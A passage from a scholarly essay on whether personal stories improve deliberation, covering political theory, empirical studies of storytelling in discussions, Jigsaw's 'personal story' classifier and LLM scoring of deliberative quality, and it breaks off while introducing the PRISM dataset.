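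Benhabib's objection therefore holds for the reasons that institutions publish, and Young can accept this without changing her position. The objection is a much weaker argument for keeping stories out of the discussions that come before a decision.

### Dryzek's two tests

As a compromise, Dryzek proposed in *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* that any form of speech be admissible if it does not coerce and if it connects the particular to the general. Arguments have to pass the same tests as stories, greetings and rhetoric. He still wanted argument to be central to deliberation, with the other forms as additions.

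Coercion includes threats, but Dryzek also had in mind the pressure a group can put on its members to tell only the approved story. The cleaner's account passes this test because she threatens nobody, and the councillors can question her and vote against her. It would fail if she brought friends to shout down anyone who asked how many people use the bus, or if campaigners had pressed passengers to keep quiet about the lifts they sometimes get from relatives.

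The test of connection requires more judgment. Dryzek saw no political point in hearing a story that concerned only its teller. The cleaner doesn't state a principle, but her experience clearly bears on other people who finish work late and can't drive. A listener who owns a car can also see why nobody should have to risk injury to get home from work. Dryzek would exclude only speech that *cannot* make the connection, so the cleaner's story passes even though she doesn't spell the connection out.

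A man might argue for keeping route 14 because his late father drove it for thirty years and the council owes his family something. He isn't coercing anybody, but as it stands his story is about a favour to one family. He could fix this by talking about what the town owes to people who served it for a long time. That he could do so this easily suggests the test is rather lenient, because an ingenious speaker can connect almost anything to something general.

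Dryzek's Bosnian example implies that a story's point counts as "general" only if it is a principle that also protects the accused group. A story that ends with "and that is what those people are like" moves from the particular to the general, but towards revenge. With this requirement added, the tests give a reasonable answer to the fear of vengeance and partly answer Gutmann and Thompson.

The two tests don't answer Miller's objection. The cleaner's story passes both, but the council still doesn't know how many passengers are in her position or what a taxi would cost. The tests determine whether people should hear a story, and a story that passes may still deserve little weight in the final decision.

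### Different places for stories and reasons

Much of this debate assumed a single meeting in which people tell stories, argue and decide. In *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012), Jane Mansbridge and several colleagues encouraged theorists to treat legislatures, courts, the media, campaign groups and everyday conversation as interdependent parts of one system. On this view, a part can help the system deliberate even if it doesn't deliberate well itself. A noisy protest, for example, may be a poor discussion but still force a legislature to consider something it had ignored.

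Dryzek moved in the same direction. In *Rhetoric in Democracy*, he argues that rhetoric helps people make claims on behalf of others and get a hearing from audiences with different commitments. In a later article, *The Forum, The System, and the Polity* (2017), he adds that individual forums make sense only as parts of a system that can combine different virtues, such as justification, reflection and inclusion, so no single forum has to supply all of them.

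On this view the cleaner's story can be useful in some places and out of place in others. In the local newspaper it could alert people who had never thought about the late bus. At the public meeting it could prompt officials to survey passengers and find out how many are in the same position. When the council votes, its published reasons should refer to the survey and to a general policy on late services. This settles much of the disagreement between Young and Benhabib, because Young was mostly concerned with how people get a hearing and Benhabib with how institutions justify what they do.

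Boswell, in *Why and How Narrative Matters in Deliberative Systems* (2013), complains that deliberative theorists have written almost nothing about narrative, although politicians, lobbyists and activists constantly talk about constructing and controlling it. Narratives in this sense are usually broader than one person's story. Examples are "the council wastes money on empty buses" and "this town has forgotten its night workers". The cleaner's account would reach more people if it fitted a narrative that some campaign was already promoting. A system with many parts may therefore spread stories useful to organised groups, whether or not those stories are typical.

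The systemic view also makes it harder to say what counts as acceptable speech. Knops, in *Rhetoric and Deliberation*, describes Dryzek's later test as one that accepts any speech that has the effect of promoting deliberation, but such effects take time to appear. An inflammatory story might ruin one meeting and lead to a careful inquiry a year later, so a demagogue can always defend a story by promising that result. There is also a risk that everyone will leave the checking to someone else. A newspaper may print the cleaner's story on the assumption that the council will look into it, while the councillors believe the story because it was printed. Dryzek's original tests are cruder, but the chair of a meeting can apply them while the person is speaking.

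## What do stories do in real discussions?

Young, Sanders and their critics argued mostly from principle and from single cases. Since then, researchers have counted stories in transcripts of real discussions and run experiments on how people react to them. They haven't all measured the same thing, so readers can easily mistake a result about one benefit of stories for evidence of another.

The cleaner's story at the council meeting could succeed in four ways. The councillors might hear her, meaning they pay attention and respond to what she said. They might respect her, and think her sensible even if they disagree. She might persuade some of them to keep the bus. And the council might reach a better decision than it would have without her. None of these guarantees the next. The cleaner could, for instance, persuade the councillors to keep a bus that almost nobody else uses.

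The evidence is strongest that stories foster respect, and weaker but encouraging that they help people be heard. Stories can also persuade people in experiments, but there is much less evidence that they persuade people in deliberation, and hardly any that they lead to better decisions.

### When people choose to tell stories

In *Is Telling Stories Good for Democracy?* (2006), Polletta and Lee studied online groups that discussed how to rebuild the World Trade Center site after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They examined 1,415 claims by 263 people in 12 groups, and compared opinions backed with personal stories with those backed with reasons.

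They concluded that a story can win a sympathetic hearing for a position that would otherwise be unlikely to get one. Jaramillo and Steiner (2014) quote their explanation in *Deliberative Transformative Moments*. A story creates an alternative reality in which listeners can identify with experiences quite unlike their own. Tellers also borrow familiar plots, which lets them present an unfamiliar view in a form that people recognise. Finally, stories are open to interpretation, which encourages tellers and listeners to work out the lesson together.

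Miller complained that no particular policy follows from an experience, but Polletta and Lee treat much the same open-endedness as an advantage. If the cleaner doesn't say whether she wants a bus, a pavement or a taxi, other people can suggest one without contradicting her.

But although participants valued stories, they told them mainly where they thought policy was not at stake. This is a problem for Young and Sanders, because the participants' own sense of what was appropriate kept stories out of the policy discussion. Polletta and Lee thought disadvantaged groups had the most to gain from a sympathetic hearing. If people in these groups stop telling stories when the discussion turns to policy, they lose that benefit just when it could affect a decision.

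The pattern also makes it harder to tell how much effect the stories themselves had. Participants chose when to tell stories, and they told them more often on some topics than on others. If people responded more warmly to stories than to reasons, that may have been partly because of the topic.

Legislators may behave similarly. Jaramillo and Steiner mention research on a Swiss parliamentary committee that spent eight sessions on a language bill. Many members told personal stories at first, but storytelling declined over time. This may be Benhabib's division of labour happening by itself, with stories giving way to general reasons as the decision approaches, or the members may have already told the stories they had.

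People sometimes use stories tactically, to disagree politely. David Ryfe noticed this in the National Issues Forums, a series of public discussions in the United States. A participant would first agree with someone and then tell a story that implied the opposite. Open contradiction would have seemed rude and probably been less persuasive. Such a story helps get the teller's view heard, but listeners may miss the disagreement.

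### Storytellers who also argue well

If Young and Sanders were right about who needs stories, one might expect some people to tell stories and others to give elaborate reasons. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) checked this in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*.

Falk and Lapesa took some of their texts from Europolis, a deliberative poll. Organisers of these events invite a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material and experts to question, and survey their opinions before and after. Europolis brought 348 people to Brussels for three days in May 2009 to discuss migration and climate change in 25 small groups, with trained facilitators and simultaneous translation. Gerber and colleagues coded all 944 speeches on migration in 13 of the groups.

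They used an updated version of the Discourse Quality Index, which researchers originally developed for scoring parliamentary debates by hand. They recorded whether each participant met each of six standards at least once: giving a sophisticated justification, appealing to the common good, showing respect for other people's arguments, showing respect for migrants, asking a question, and telling a story. A "story" could be any use of personal narrative or experience, so it included what this debate calls testimony.

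To see whether the six standards belonged together, they used a model from educational testing:

P(a participant meets a standard) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − α)))

Here β is the participant's ability, α is the difficulty of the standard, and γ is how closely meeting the standard depends on ability. The formula has the same form as the one for training reward models, except that the gap is between a person and a standard instead of between two answers. The γ for storytelling was clearly positive, like those of the other standards. People who gave sophisticated justifications were also more likely to tell stories. If storytelling were a separate style that less skilled speakers fell back on, its γ would have been near zero or negative.

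Storytelling was the easiest standard to meet, and a participant of average ability had a 70% chance of meeting it. The chance was about 50% for each of the two kinds of respect and for appeals to the common good, and 37% for sophisticated justification. These percentages partly reflect how strictly the researchers defined each standard, since one mention of a personal experience counted as storytelling, while a sophisticated justification needed several well-developed arguments.

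Jaramillo and Steiner report that the political theorist Claudia Landwehr predicted that people who argue better would also tell stories better. The Europolis result fits that prediction, and it supports Dryzek's worry that storytelling has a hierarchy of its own. Working-class participants scored lower on the combined scale, but only if they came from southern, central or eastern Europe. Those from central and eastern Europe gave no sophisticated justifications in the whole discussion. Gender made no reliable difference.

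Stories may still be useful to people who argue badly. Far more people could tell a story than give a sophisticated justification, so a chair who welcomes stories will probably hear from more people. But less skilled speakers were somewhat more likely to report keeping thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would react (the correlation was −0.28), even though the discussions had facilitators and stories were common.

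### Former enemies in Bogotá

Jaramillo and Steiner looked at what happens right after someone tells a story. In 2008, their research group organised 28 discussions among 342 former fighters in Colombia's civil war. Some had belonged to left-wing guerrilla groups and others to right-wing paramilitaries, and they had recently been shooting at each other. Most were young men with little education. They had to attend regular sessions with tutors to receive a government stipend, and taking part in one discussion excused them from some of these sessions.

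The moderators asked how people on the left and right, including guerrillas and paramilitaries, could live together in peace, and then did not steer the conversation. The participants received no briefing material, and nobody encouraged them to be reasonable.

Jaramillo and Steiner looked for turning points in six of the groups. They listened to the recordings and judged whether each contribution kept the discussion at a high level, kept it at a low level, or moved it from one to the other. A discussion was at a high level if people listened to each other with respect and stayed on a topic connected to the peace process. A contribution lowered the level if it went off topic or made so little sense that nobody could easily continue from it. When they separately classified 107 contributions from one group, they agreed on 98.

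In one discussion, Arturo, a former guerrilla, brought up a "social pyramid" that he attributed to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, and the conversation drifted into vague remarks about social class. Ernesto, a former paramilitary, then described getting lost with a cousin and a friend in a wealthy part of Bogotá. Residents phoned the police to report suspicious strangers, and the police questioned the three and told them to leave. Ernesto said that what people were calling stratification was really discrimination.

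Another former paramilitary followed with a story from Cartagena. Residents there, fearing for their children, had gone on the news to demand that a group of demobilised fighters leave. Arturo then asked everyone how people so different, rich and poor, guerrillas and paramilitaries, could contribute to living together in peace.

Ernesto never mentioned the peace process, but his story gave former enemies something in common, since people were turning both sides away. It also gave Arturo, who had been floundering, a way back into the discussion. This is good evidence that people heard Ernesto, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about the peace process or that the group's ideas for peace improved.

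Across the six groups, Jaramillo and Steiner found 60 turning points, 30 upward and 30 downward. Personal stories triggered seven of the upward turns and five of the downward ones. These numbers are too small to show that stories help more often than they harm. Because stories that changed nothing weren't counted, a moderator also can't use the numbers to predict how a story will affect a discussion.

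Part of the result also follows almost automatically from the scoring. Jaramillo and Steiner count a relevant story as a good justification and irrelevant talk as a drop in level, so a relevant story can raise the level and a rambling one can lower it. What other people said next is better evidence, because the definitions don't determine that.

Some of the "stories" were barely stories. After a former guerrilla made a vulgar remark about a high-society woman, a former paramilitary called Diana brought the group back to its subject by saying that they had all demobilised to leave that way of life and be with their families, and that they now faced total stigmatisation. In this debate, her statement counts as testimony. She spoke in the first person plural, as the organisers of the Oregon meetings had asked their participants to do.

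Steiner, Jaramillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rationality and Deliberative Transformative Moments*, found that rational arguments and personal stories were about equally important in raising a discussion from a low level to a high one. This fits the view of Young, who wanted both. It gives less support to the view that deeply divided groups need stories because rational arguments don't work on them.

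### Respect from political opponents

It is hard to separate the effect of a story from the effect of its teller using transcripts, but experiments can do it because the researcher decides who hears a story and who hears something else. The best-known set of experiments is in *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021), which reports 15 studies, nearly all with Americans.

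When 251 people were asked what would make them respect an opponent's opinion on a moral issue, about 56% mentioned facts and statistics, and 21% mentioned personal experience. But people tended to react the other way when they met an opposing view. In one experiment, participants read about people who disagreed with them on taxes, coal or guns, based on either personal experience or facts they had learned. Participants respected the opponents with personal experience more, by 0.38 of a standard deviation, and thought them more rational.

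Kubin and colleagues measured respect with questions such as whether the participant would be considerate of the opponent's point of view. For rationality, they asked whether the opponent was logical for holding their position. Participants didn't have to agree with the opponent, and the researchers say explicitly that they left persuasion aside.

They also tested this face to face. A research assistant posing as a passer-by talked about guns with 153 people in two North Carolina towns, always taking the opposite side and supporting it with either experiences or facts. Based on what participants said, coders who didn't know the purpose of each conversation judged that participants treated the assistant as more rational, and with more respect, when the assistant used experiences rather than facts.

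Some experiences won much more respect than others. Those involving harm, such as using a gun to protect one's family from an intruder, won the most. Taking a firearm safety course won less, but still more than facts did. An experience unrelated to guns, such as a business going bankrupt, won no more respect than facts. Personal stories also won more respect than anecdotes about other people. On average, participants rated their respect for opponents at 5.08 when the opponents had suffered themselves, 4.66 when a friend or relative had, and 4.21 when the opponents had only read about someone who had.

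In a further experiment, the opponent was a Black woman who disagreed with participants about gun laws. Participants rated their respect for her at 5.40 on average when she gave a personal experience, 5.05 when she gave facts and 4.70 when she gave no justification. This is encouraging for Young and Sanders, but every participant read about the same kind of speaker, so the experiment can't show whether a white man would have gained more from the same story. In a review of the article, the Polarization Research Lab criticises it for paying little attention to how opponents' social identities affect their willingness to accept each other's facts and stories.

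The results were weaker in real political broadcasts. Kubin and colleagues analysed 137 interviews in which hosts on CNN or Fox News questioned guests from the opposing political side. Hosts treated guests who relied more on experiences as somewhat more rational (a correlation of 0.20), but there was no significant overall effect on respect. This may be an unusually hard test, because television hosts have an audience to please.

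The article's summary figure for the combined effect on respect, 1.86 standard deviations, also looks too large. Calculated from the article's averages, the gaps between experiences and facts in individual experiments are mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and none reaches 1. An effect of that size is still useful, but it will leave many opponents unmoved.

### Why opponents doubt facts more than stories

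Kubin and colleagues think that stories earn respect because they are hard to doubt, whereas anyone can answer a statistic with another statistic. To test this, they varied three things: whether the other person agreed or disagreed with the participant, whether the subject was moral (such as gun policy) or not (such as which blender to buy), and whether the person gave facts or an experience. Participants doubted facts from an opponent on a moral subject far more than any other combination.

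Personal experience had an advantage only in moral disagreements. When people already agreed, or disagreed about something non-moral such as blenders, facts earned just as much respect. A result about gun control therefore can't support a general rule that personal stories improve answers or comments.

The last of the 15 studies, on immigration, compared an ordinary person's experience with a scientist's own research. Participants thought the experience was truer than the research. They rated the scientist and the storyteller about equally rational, but respected the scientist slightly less (4.46) than the storyteller (4.64). An ordinary person who cited facts received the least respect of the three (4.04). Participants who strongly valued science respected the scientist and the storyteller equally.

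This explanation partly confirms the objection that listeners find stories hard to contest, and suggests that this difficulty is one reason stories win respect. That is harmless if the story is true and the council later checks how common the problem is, but dangerous if the story is false, or true but very unusual. Axios' *Personal stories have power in political arguments* (2021) notes that the same pull can help spread misinformation.

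### Replications and follow-ups

The closest thing to an independent replication is *Personal Narratives Build Trust Across Ideological Divides*, by Hagmann, Minson and Tinsley. They ran five preregistered experiments, and an earlier version of the paper gives a total of 3,423 participants. They measured trust instead of respect, so the experiments don't repeat the original procedure. People trusted an ideological opponent more when the opponent told a revealing story about themselves than when the opponent gave data or told a story about somebody else. This held even when the researchers carefully matched the content of the messages.

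Hagmann and colleagues explain the result differently, arguing that listeners trust storytellers because they seem vulnerable, especially if the story reveals hardship. Kubin and colleagues emphasise that experiences are hard to doubt and make an opponent seem rational. Both explanations could be true, but they have different implications. If the effect depends on vulnerability, people should gain less from a story they risk nothing by telling.

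The two sets of results also differ on competence. Hagmann and colleagues found that people preferred to work with the storyteller when a task required trust, but with the person who gave data when it required cognitive ability. So when Kubin's participants rated a storyteller as "rational", they may have meant that the person had an understandable reason for their view, without thinking the person would be good at working out a budget.

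Later work by members of the original team is consistent with their first article. *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences*, by Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski, reports four studies in two countries, on guns and climate policy. Journalists and social media users who combined facts with personal experiences could make people more tolerant of opponents and less inclined to dehumanise them. Hagmann and colleagues likewise found that adding data to a personal story did not reduce trust. The cleaner can therefore mention how many people use the bus without losing whatever her story has gained her.

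### Changing minds

Respect is a separate outcome from persuasion, though it might make persuasion easier. In an interview with the writer Daniela Blei, Hagmann guessed that there are hundreds of papers on stories and persuasion but only a handful on other outcomes. Much of this research concerns messages that people read, watch or hear alone, with no one replying.

*The Personal is Political* (2025) tested whether accounts of personal experience with abortion could change attitudes to it, which are notoriously hard to change. Experiments usually assign everyone something to read, but in ordinary life people choose, and those who choose a personal story may differ from those who don't. This experiment combined free choice with assignment to take account of people's preferences. Personal narratives reached a broader audience and were more persuasive than the appeals they were compared with.

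Kubin and colleagues cite a large study in which stories shifted people's views in conversations about contentious issues when the persuader also listened without judging. Campaigners who use this method ask for the other person's stories as well as telling their own, so the listening may matter as much as the telling. The method is also very different from deliberation among equals, because the campaigner arrives with a fixed view and isn't expected to give it up.

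The evidence on opinion change in Europolis is about reasons. Gerber and colleagues found that participants' views on immigration moved further in groups where speakers justified their positions better. The quality of justification didn't predict which way views moved, and there was no sign that people simply moved towards their group's average opinion. With only 13 groups, the result barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. An earlier analysis, based on participants' own ratings of the discussion, had found no such link.

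Gerber and colleagues didn't run the same test for stories. They could have, since the amount of storytelling differed between groups, but they concentrated on justification because it is central to deliberative theory and best separated strong from weak deliberators. Europolis therefore doesn't show that reasons change minds and stories don't. It might also be hard to tell whether reasons or stories had changed minds, since the same people tended to provide both.

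### Better decisions

To find out whether stories improve decisions, researchers would need a way to judge decisions independently of the discussion. For the council, they might check a year later whether night workers could still get home safely, and at what cost. They would also need to compare it with similar councils that decided without hearing any stories. None of these studies included an independent measure or a comparison of this kind.

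Deliberative polls are particularly unsuited to the question because their designers avoid asking participants for a joint decision, to protect them from social pressure. Some of the Colombian groups had to agree on recommendations, but Jaramillo and Steiner measured how well the discussion flowed and didn't assess the recommendations.

Kubin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether personal experiences improve policy. They suggest that people might share experiences early in a conversation, to establish respect, and bring in facts when they get to the details. This sounds sensible and resembles what the Swiss committee did with its language bill. But their own experiments give a reason to be cautious about leaving the facts until later, because people who find one person's experience truer than a scientist's research may have made up their minds by then.

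## How did "personal story" become a machine-scored sign of constructive talk?

Gerber and colleagues counted storytelling among their six standards at Europolis, but the Discourse Quality Index originally had no code for it. Steenbergen and colleagues introduced the index in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), using a debate in the British House of Commons as their example. They took its principles from Habermas, restricted it to behaviour that coders can observe, and gave detailed instructions to make the coding reliable. The index covers how openly people can take part, how well they justify their demands, whether they appeal to the common good, how much respect they show, and whether they are constructive.

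In this scheme, a demand is a proposal about what the decision should be, and coders skip any contribution without one. They would code the cleaner's speech if she asked the council to keep the buses, but not if she only described her walk home, although that would have been enough for Sanders.

Later researchers added a code for storytelling, which records "whether participants use personal narratives or experiences". According to the reference entry *Storytelling (Online Discussions/Discussion Quality)*, one German study used it on 1,176 online comments and 381 letters to local newspapers about the renaming of streets and squares. The code shows how often people tell stories, but coders don't have to decide whether a story is true or typical. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list sincerity and the substantive quality of arguments among the things the index misses.

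The code also doesn't specify how much a story should count. To rank two speeches, a researcher must decide whether a story makes up for a weak argument. Even the older codes have no agreed threshold for good deliberation, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites*.

### A box for raters to tick

Jigsaw's interest in personal stories came from research on newspaper comments. Moderators at the *New York Times* highlight comments they think are especially good, and a 2015 study found that these picks tended to share personal experience. They were also longer, averaging 127 words compared with 82 for other comments.

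*Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) made personal experience part of its definition of a constructive comment. Three of its five authors worked at Jigsaw. Crowd workers labeled 12,000 comments from the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, with three to five people reading each comment and the article it responded to. The workers ticked any constructive characteristics they noticed: a solution, specific points, evidence, a personal story or experience, or a contribution that encouraged dialogue. They also ticked faults such as sarcasm and irrelevance, and judged whether the comment was constructive overall.

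Kolhatkar and colleagues present as constructive a comment about a Canadian politician's promise of national childcare. The commenter recalls working in Calgary in the early 1990s with a strategist who told a candidate to promise national daycare because it would win votes and he wouldn't have to do it. The story gives readers a reason to suspect the new promise, though it can't show that this politician was insincere.

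Kolhatkar and colleagues then estimated how strongly each characteristic predicted the overall verdict. For each extra rater who saw a personal story, the odds of a "constructive" label rose by a factor of about 1.7 (a coefficient of 0.53). Personal story was the weakest predictor of the five positive characteristics. Encouraging dialogue was the strongest, with a factor of about 2.2.

This is weak evidence that stories improve discussion. The raters had picked "personal story" from a list of constructive characteristics, so they would be expected to then call such comments constructive more often. Kolhatkar and colleagues accept that asking several questions together may have affected the answers. The estimate also does not account for length, which was the best predictor among the simple features they tried, and comments with stories are likely to be longer.

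### What Jigsaw's score measures

In April 2024 Jigsaw announced a set of experimental "bridging attributes" for Perspective. These are features of a comment that Perspective scores as signs of constructive conversation: affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal story, reasoning and respect. They were intended for ranking, so that a platform could put the most nuanced or compassionate comments at the top instead of those with the most likes, according to TIME's report on the launch, quoted by beSpacific. They remained secondary to the main attributes that Jigsaw lists in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which all concern abuse, such as insults, threats and profanity.

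In November 2023, Jigsaw defined a "personal story" as any experience or story of the writer's own, or of someone the writer knows. By the time Kyrychenko and colleagues used the tool, the definition required a personal experience or story "as a source of support" for what the comment states. This change brings stories closer to reason-giving. Young thought stories could support a claim, but also that they could come before any claim. Carmita Wood, for example, told other women what her boss had done before they had a term for that wrong.

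The November 2023 model card, a short technical description of the classifiers, appears in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024). Jigsaw collected thousands of comments and asked three to ten people whether each one contained a given attribute. The share who said yes became the comment's label, so if six out of ten raters saw a personal story, the label was 0.6. Jigsaw then trained a version of PaLM 2, one of Google's language models, to predict these labels from the text.

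The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to think the comment contains a personal story. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean the story is good, or that 80% of the comment is story. An invented account can score as high as a true one if it reads the same way. Kyrychenko and colleagues later applied the scores to AI answers, although Jigsaw had trained the classifiers on comments.

The model card's example of a personal story shows how loosely raters might apply the term. In it, a teacher of English at Rutgers University reports what a European student said in class about seeing empty cars with their engines running and houses lit up at night. The teacher adds only that they could just shrug in embarrassment. Most of the observations are the student's, so under the definition used in this debate, the comment is largely an anecdote about someone else.

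Still, given one comment with a personal story and one without, the classifier would score the story higher about 96% of the time. The figures were 87% for curiosity and 86% for constructiveness, which at that stage had the definition Jigsaw later gave to "reasoning". The gap is unsurprising, since a phrase like "when I was" is easier to spot than a well-reasoned point. Saltz and colleagues had also tried classifiers for compassion, nuance, similarity and respect, but they chose personal story, curiosity and constructiveness for Jigsaw's experiment because those classifiers performed best.

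People often disagree when they rate comments for attributes like these. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes two pilots in which crowd workers did so. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored between 0.09 and 0.25 in the first pilot, and between 0.12 and 0.43 in the second, after the researchers had improved the definitions. The researchers then hired a small group of annotators who met every week to discuss difficult examples, and whose objections during training led to clearer definitions. The researchers report better agreement with this approach than with the usual methods, but the six attributes rated this way didn't include personal story.

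### Did ranking by stories help?

Saltz and colleagues, who all worked at Jigsaw, tested personal stories as a way to rank comments. They showed 460 American news readers a mock-up of the comments under two *New York Times* articles, a list of New York's best restaurants and an opinion piece about political delusion. For each article, one group saw ten comments in the newspaper's own order, and the others saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. Participants then rated the comment sections, for example on how informative they were and whether other commenters would treat a newcomer with respect.

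The table gives Jigsaw's definitions in paraphrase, with the significant differences from the newspaper's order.

| Attribute | What the comment does | Result of ranking by it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (then "constructiveness") | Makes specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect or provocation | Politics: less hostile, more informative, trustworthy and interesting. Restaurants: more informative |
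| Curiosity | Asks questions to understand a person or idea better | Politics: as for reasoning, and more respectful. Restaurants: no difference |
| Personal story | Supports its statements with a personal experience or story | Politics: no difference. Restaurants: more informative |
| Nuance | Includes several points of view, or useful detail and context | Not tested |
| Compassion | Shows concern or support for other people's feelings | Not tested |
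| Respect | Shows appreciation, or acknowledges that another person has a point | Not tested |
| Affinity | Mentions interests, motives or outlooks shared with others | Not tested |

Stories thus helped in the discussion with the lowest stakes. Readers of the restaurant comments liked "true experiences people have had", which makes sense if they were choosing a restaurant. Under the political article, readers complained of emotion and bias in the stories. One participant said they didn't usually spend much time looking for "one-off anecdotes", which is close to Miller's objection. Polletta and Lee's participants had also told stories mostly on subjects where they thought policy wasn't at stake.

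The experiment doesn't contradict Kubin and colleagues' finding that people respected a political opponent more for telling a relevant story. Kubin and colleagues asked participants about the opponent, whereas Saltz and colleagues asked how participants expected other commenters to behave. The experiment used one set of ten comments for each ranking, so the result may reflect those particular stories more than stories in general. Participants only looked at the comments and didn't reply, so the experiment couldn't show whether ranking by any attribute leads to a better conversation.

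Jigsaw announced "personal story" as a bridging attribute in the same month that this paper appeared. Apart from the experiment, Saltz and colleagues cited two earlier studies in support of the attribute, the one by Kolhatkar and colleagues and one that linked personal disclosure to conversations that turned out well. Some later research is more encouraging about who takes part. *Personal Narratives Empower Politically Disinclined Individuals to Engage in Political Discussions* (2025) starts from the finding that many people avoid political discussions because they feel they don't know enough, and argues that they can draw on their own experience instead. That would benefit the people telling the stories, but a platform that ranks comments is trying to serve readers.

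Few platforms will get the chance to find out, because Perspective is about to close. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool, and it is offering no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson about the infrastructure researchers use for measurement. Anyone who has saved the scores can go on analysing them, but won't be able to score new comments or check how the service would have scored a slightly different story.

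### Asking a language model instead

Researchers can now describe a standard in a sentence and have a general-purpose language model apply it. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) did this with transcripts from a Stanford platform where small groups discuss an issue by video without a human moderator. They gave GPT-4 each statement along with everything the group had said on that agenda item, and asked it to rate the statement from 1 to 5 on justification, novelty, whether it built on the discussion, and whether it would improve what followed.

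The justification criterion on the list leaves room for testimony, since it is worded "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". The cleaner's story would presumably get a 5. A councillor who gave the exact cost per passenger but no example might get a 1 or 2 from a rater who took the wording literally. Gutmann and Thompson would count the cost as part of a justification and want to know what principle connects the story to the policy. Gelauff and colleagues adapted this criterion and two others from work on assessing students in online courses, where one suggested question was whether participants draw on their own experience.

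They compared GPT-4's ratings of 30 statements with those of eight research assistants. GPT-4 came closer to the average of the other assistants' ratings than a single assistant did, but pairs of assistants came closer than GPT-4 on justification, and groups of three came closer on every criterion. This shows that the model can apply the criteria about as well as a person, but not that an anecdote is a justification, because the assistants were applying the same wording.

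*AQuA* (2024), another automatic measure, scores a comment on many aspects of deliberation and combines the scores. Each aspect is weighted by how closely it tracks crowd workers' opinions about which comments are deliberative. This avoids relying on a few researchers' idea of good discussion, but it is aggregation again. If crowd workers think emotional stories don't belong in a serious discussion, the weights will reflect that, and the measure will include the kind of internal exclusion Young described.

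### The same feature in two datasets

Researchers can detect stories without taking a view on their value. In *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?*, for instance, Antoniak, Mire and colleagues (2023) worked on detecting stories across online communities. Once a program can find stories, researchers can run it on texts that other people have already judged and see how those containing stories were rated.

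Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, used a language model to detect stories in two datasets. They trained ten copies of the model on texts in which people had marked personal experiences and stories, including some texts from Europolis. They averaged the ten copies' estimates to get the probability that a new text contained a story. On texts held back from training, the detector had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of stories the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

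One dataset contains about 5,300 short arguments that club members and audiences wrote at debating events, on subjects such as gambling and vegetarianism. Between 15 and 17 people judged each argument, and its score is the share who approved of it. Taken alone, storytelling lowered this score. The coefficient of −0.182 means that an argument that certainly contained a story would be expected to win about 18 percentage points less approval than one that certainly didn't.

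The other dataset is 11,567 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Quensel and colleagues used pairs of comments on the same post, one with a delta and one without. Here storytelling raised the odds of a delta by a factor of 1.148. If a comment without a story had a 50% chance of earning a delta, a comment with a story would have about a 53% chance.

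Both effects were statistically significant, but storytelling explained less than half a percent of the variation in the debate scores and even less on ChangeMyView. Only 45 of the debate arguments (0.8%) contained a story, compared with 19.8% of the Reddit comments. The organisers had told the debate writers to keep their arguments impersonal and under 37 words, so the 45 arguments with stories arguably went against the instructions.

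Length may account for some of the Reddit result. Quensel and colleagues also counted hedges, words such as "probably" that express uncertainty. Comments with more hedges won more deltas, but those with more hedges *per word* won fewer. The most likely explanation is that longer comments persuade more people and also contain more hedges and stories.

The negative result for debate arguments isn't stable either. Quensel and colleagues built larger models in which the effect of one feature could depend on another, and report that storytelling then had a positive effect in both datasets. The model for debate arguments includes a combined term for stories and hedges, so its positive storytelling term applies only to arguments without hedges. Perhaps raters disliked hesitant stories more than stories in general. For ChangeMyView, the final model in the paper's appendix has no storytelling term,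 so the evidence of a positive effect there comes from the simpler analyses.

The difference may also come from the raters' instructions. The debate raters were asked whether they would recommend the argument, exactly as it stood, to a friend preparing a speech. One argument defends social media on the grounds that it put the writer back in touch with a childhood friend shortly before that friend died. It scored 0.6, while an impersonal argument about gambling and bankruptcy scored 1.0. A rater could find the story moving and relevant and still say no, because the person giving the speech would be claiming someone else's bereavement. On ChangeMyView, people tell their own stories, and success depends only on whether one reader changed their mind.

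The cleaner would probably do badly on the debate raters' question, since nobody else could truthfully give her speech. She might win a delta from a car owner who had never thought about the late bus, and she would score close to 1 on Jigsaw's classifier whether or not anyone believed her. The result for the same story depends on which standard researchers chose before they measured anything.

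## Do people mark down AI answers that contain personal stories?

In PRISM, Kyrychenko and colleagues found that answers scoring higher on Jigsaw's classifier for personal stories tended to get lower ratings. The effect is moderate, and the evidence is a correlation, so something other than the stories may explain the lower ratings. Even a moderate dislike matters for training, because optimizing for high ratings can lead a model to avoid personal stories almost entirely.

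### What PRISM's participants were rating

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports on 1,500 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 1,396 of them went on to talk with the models. About two thirds were White, nearly six in ten had a degree, and all wrote in English.

The researchers asked each person to have six conversations, two of each of three types. In an unguided conversation, people could talk about anything. In a values-guided one, they raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family. In a controversy-guided one, they raised something that people in their community or country would disagree about. The controversy-guided conversations are the closest PRISM comes to public discussion, and they include many prompts about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

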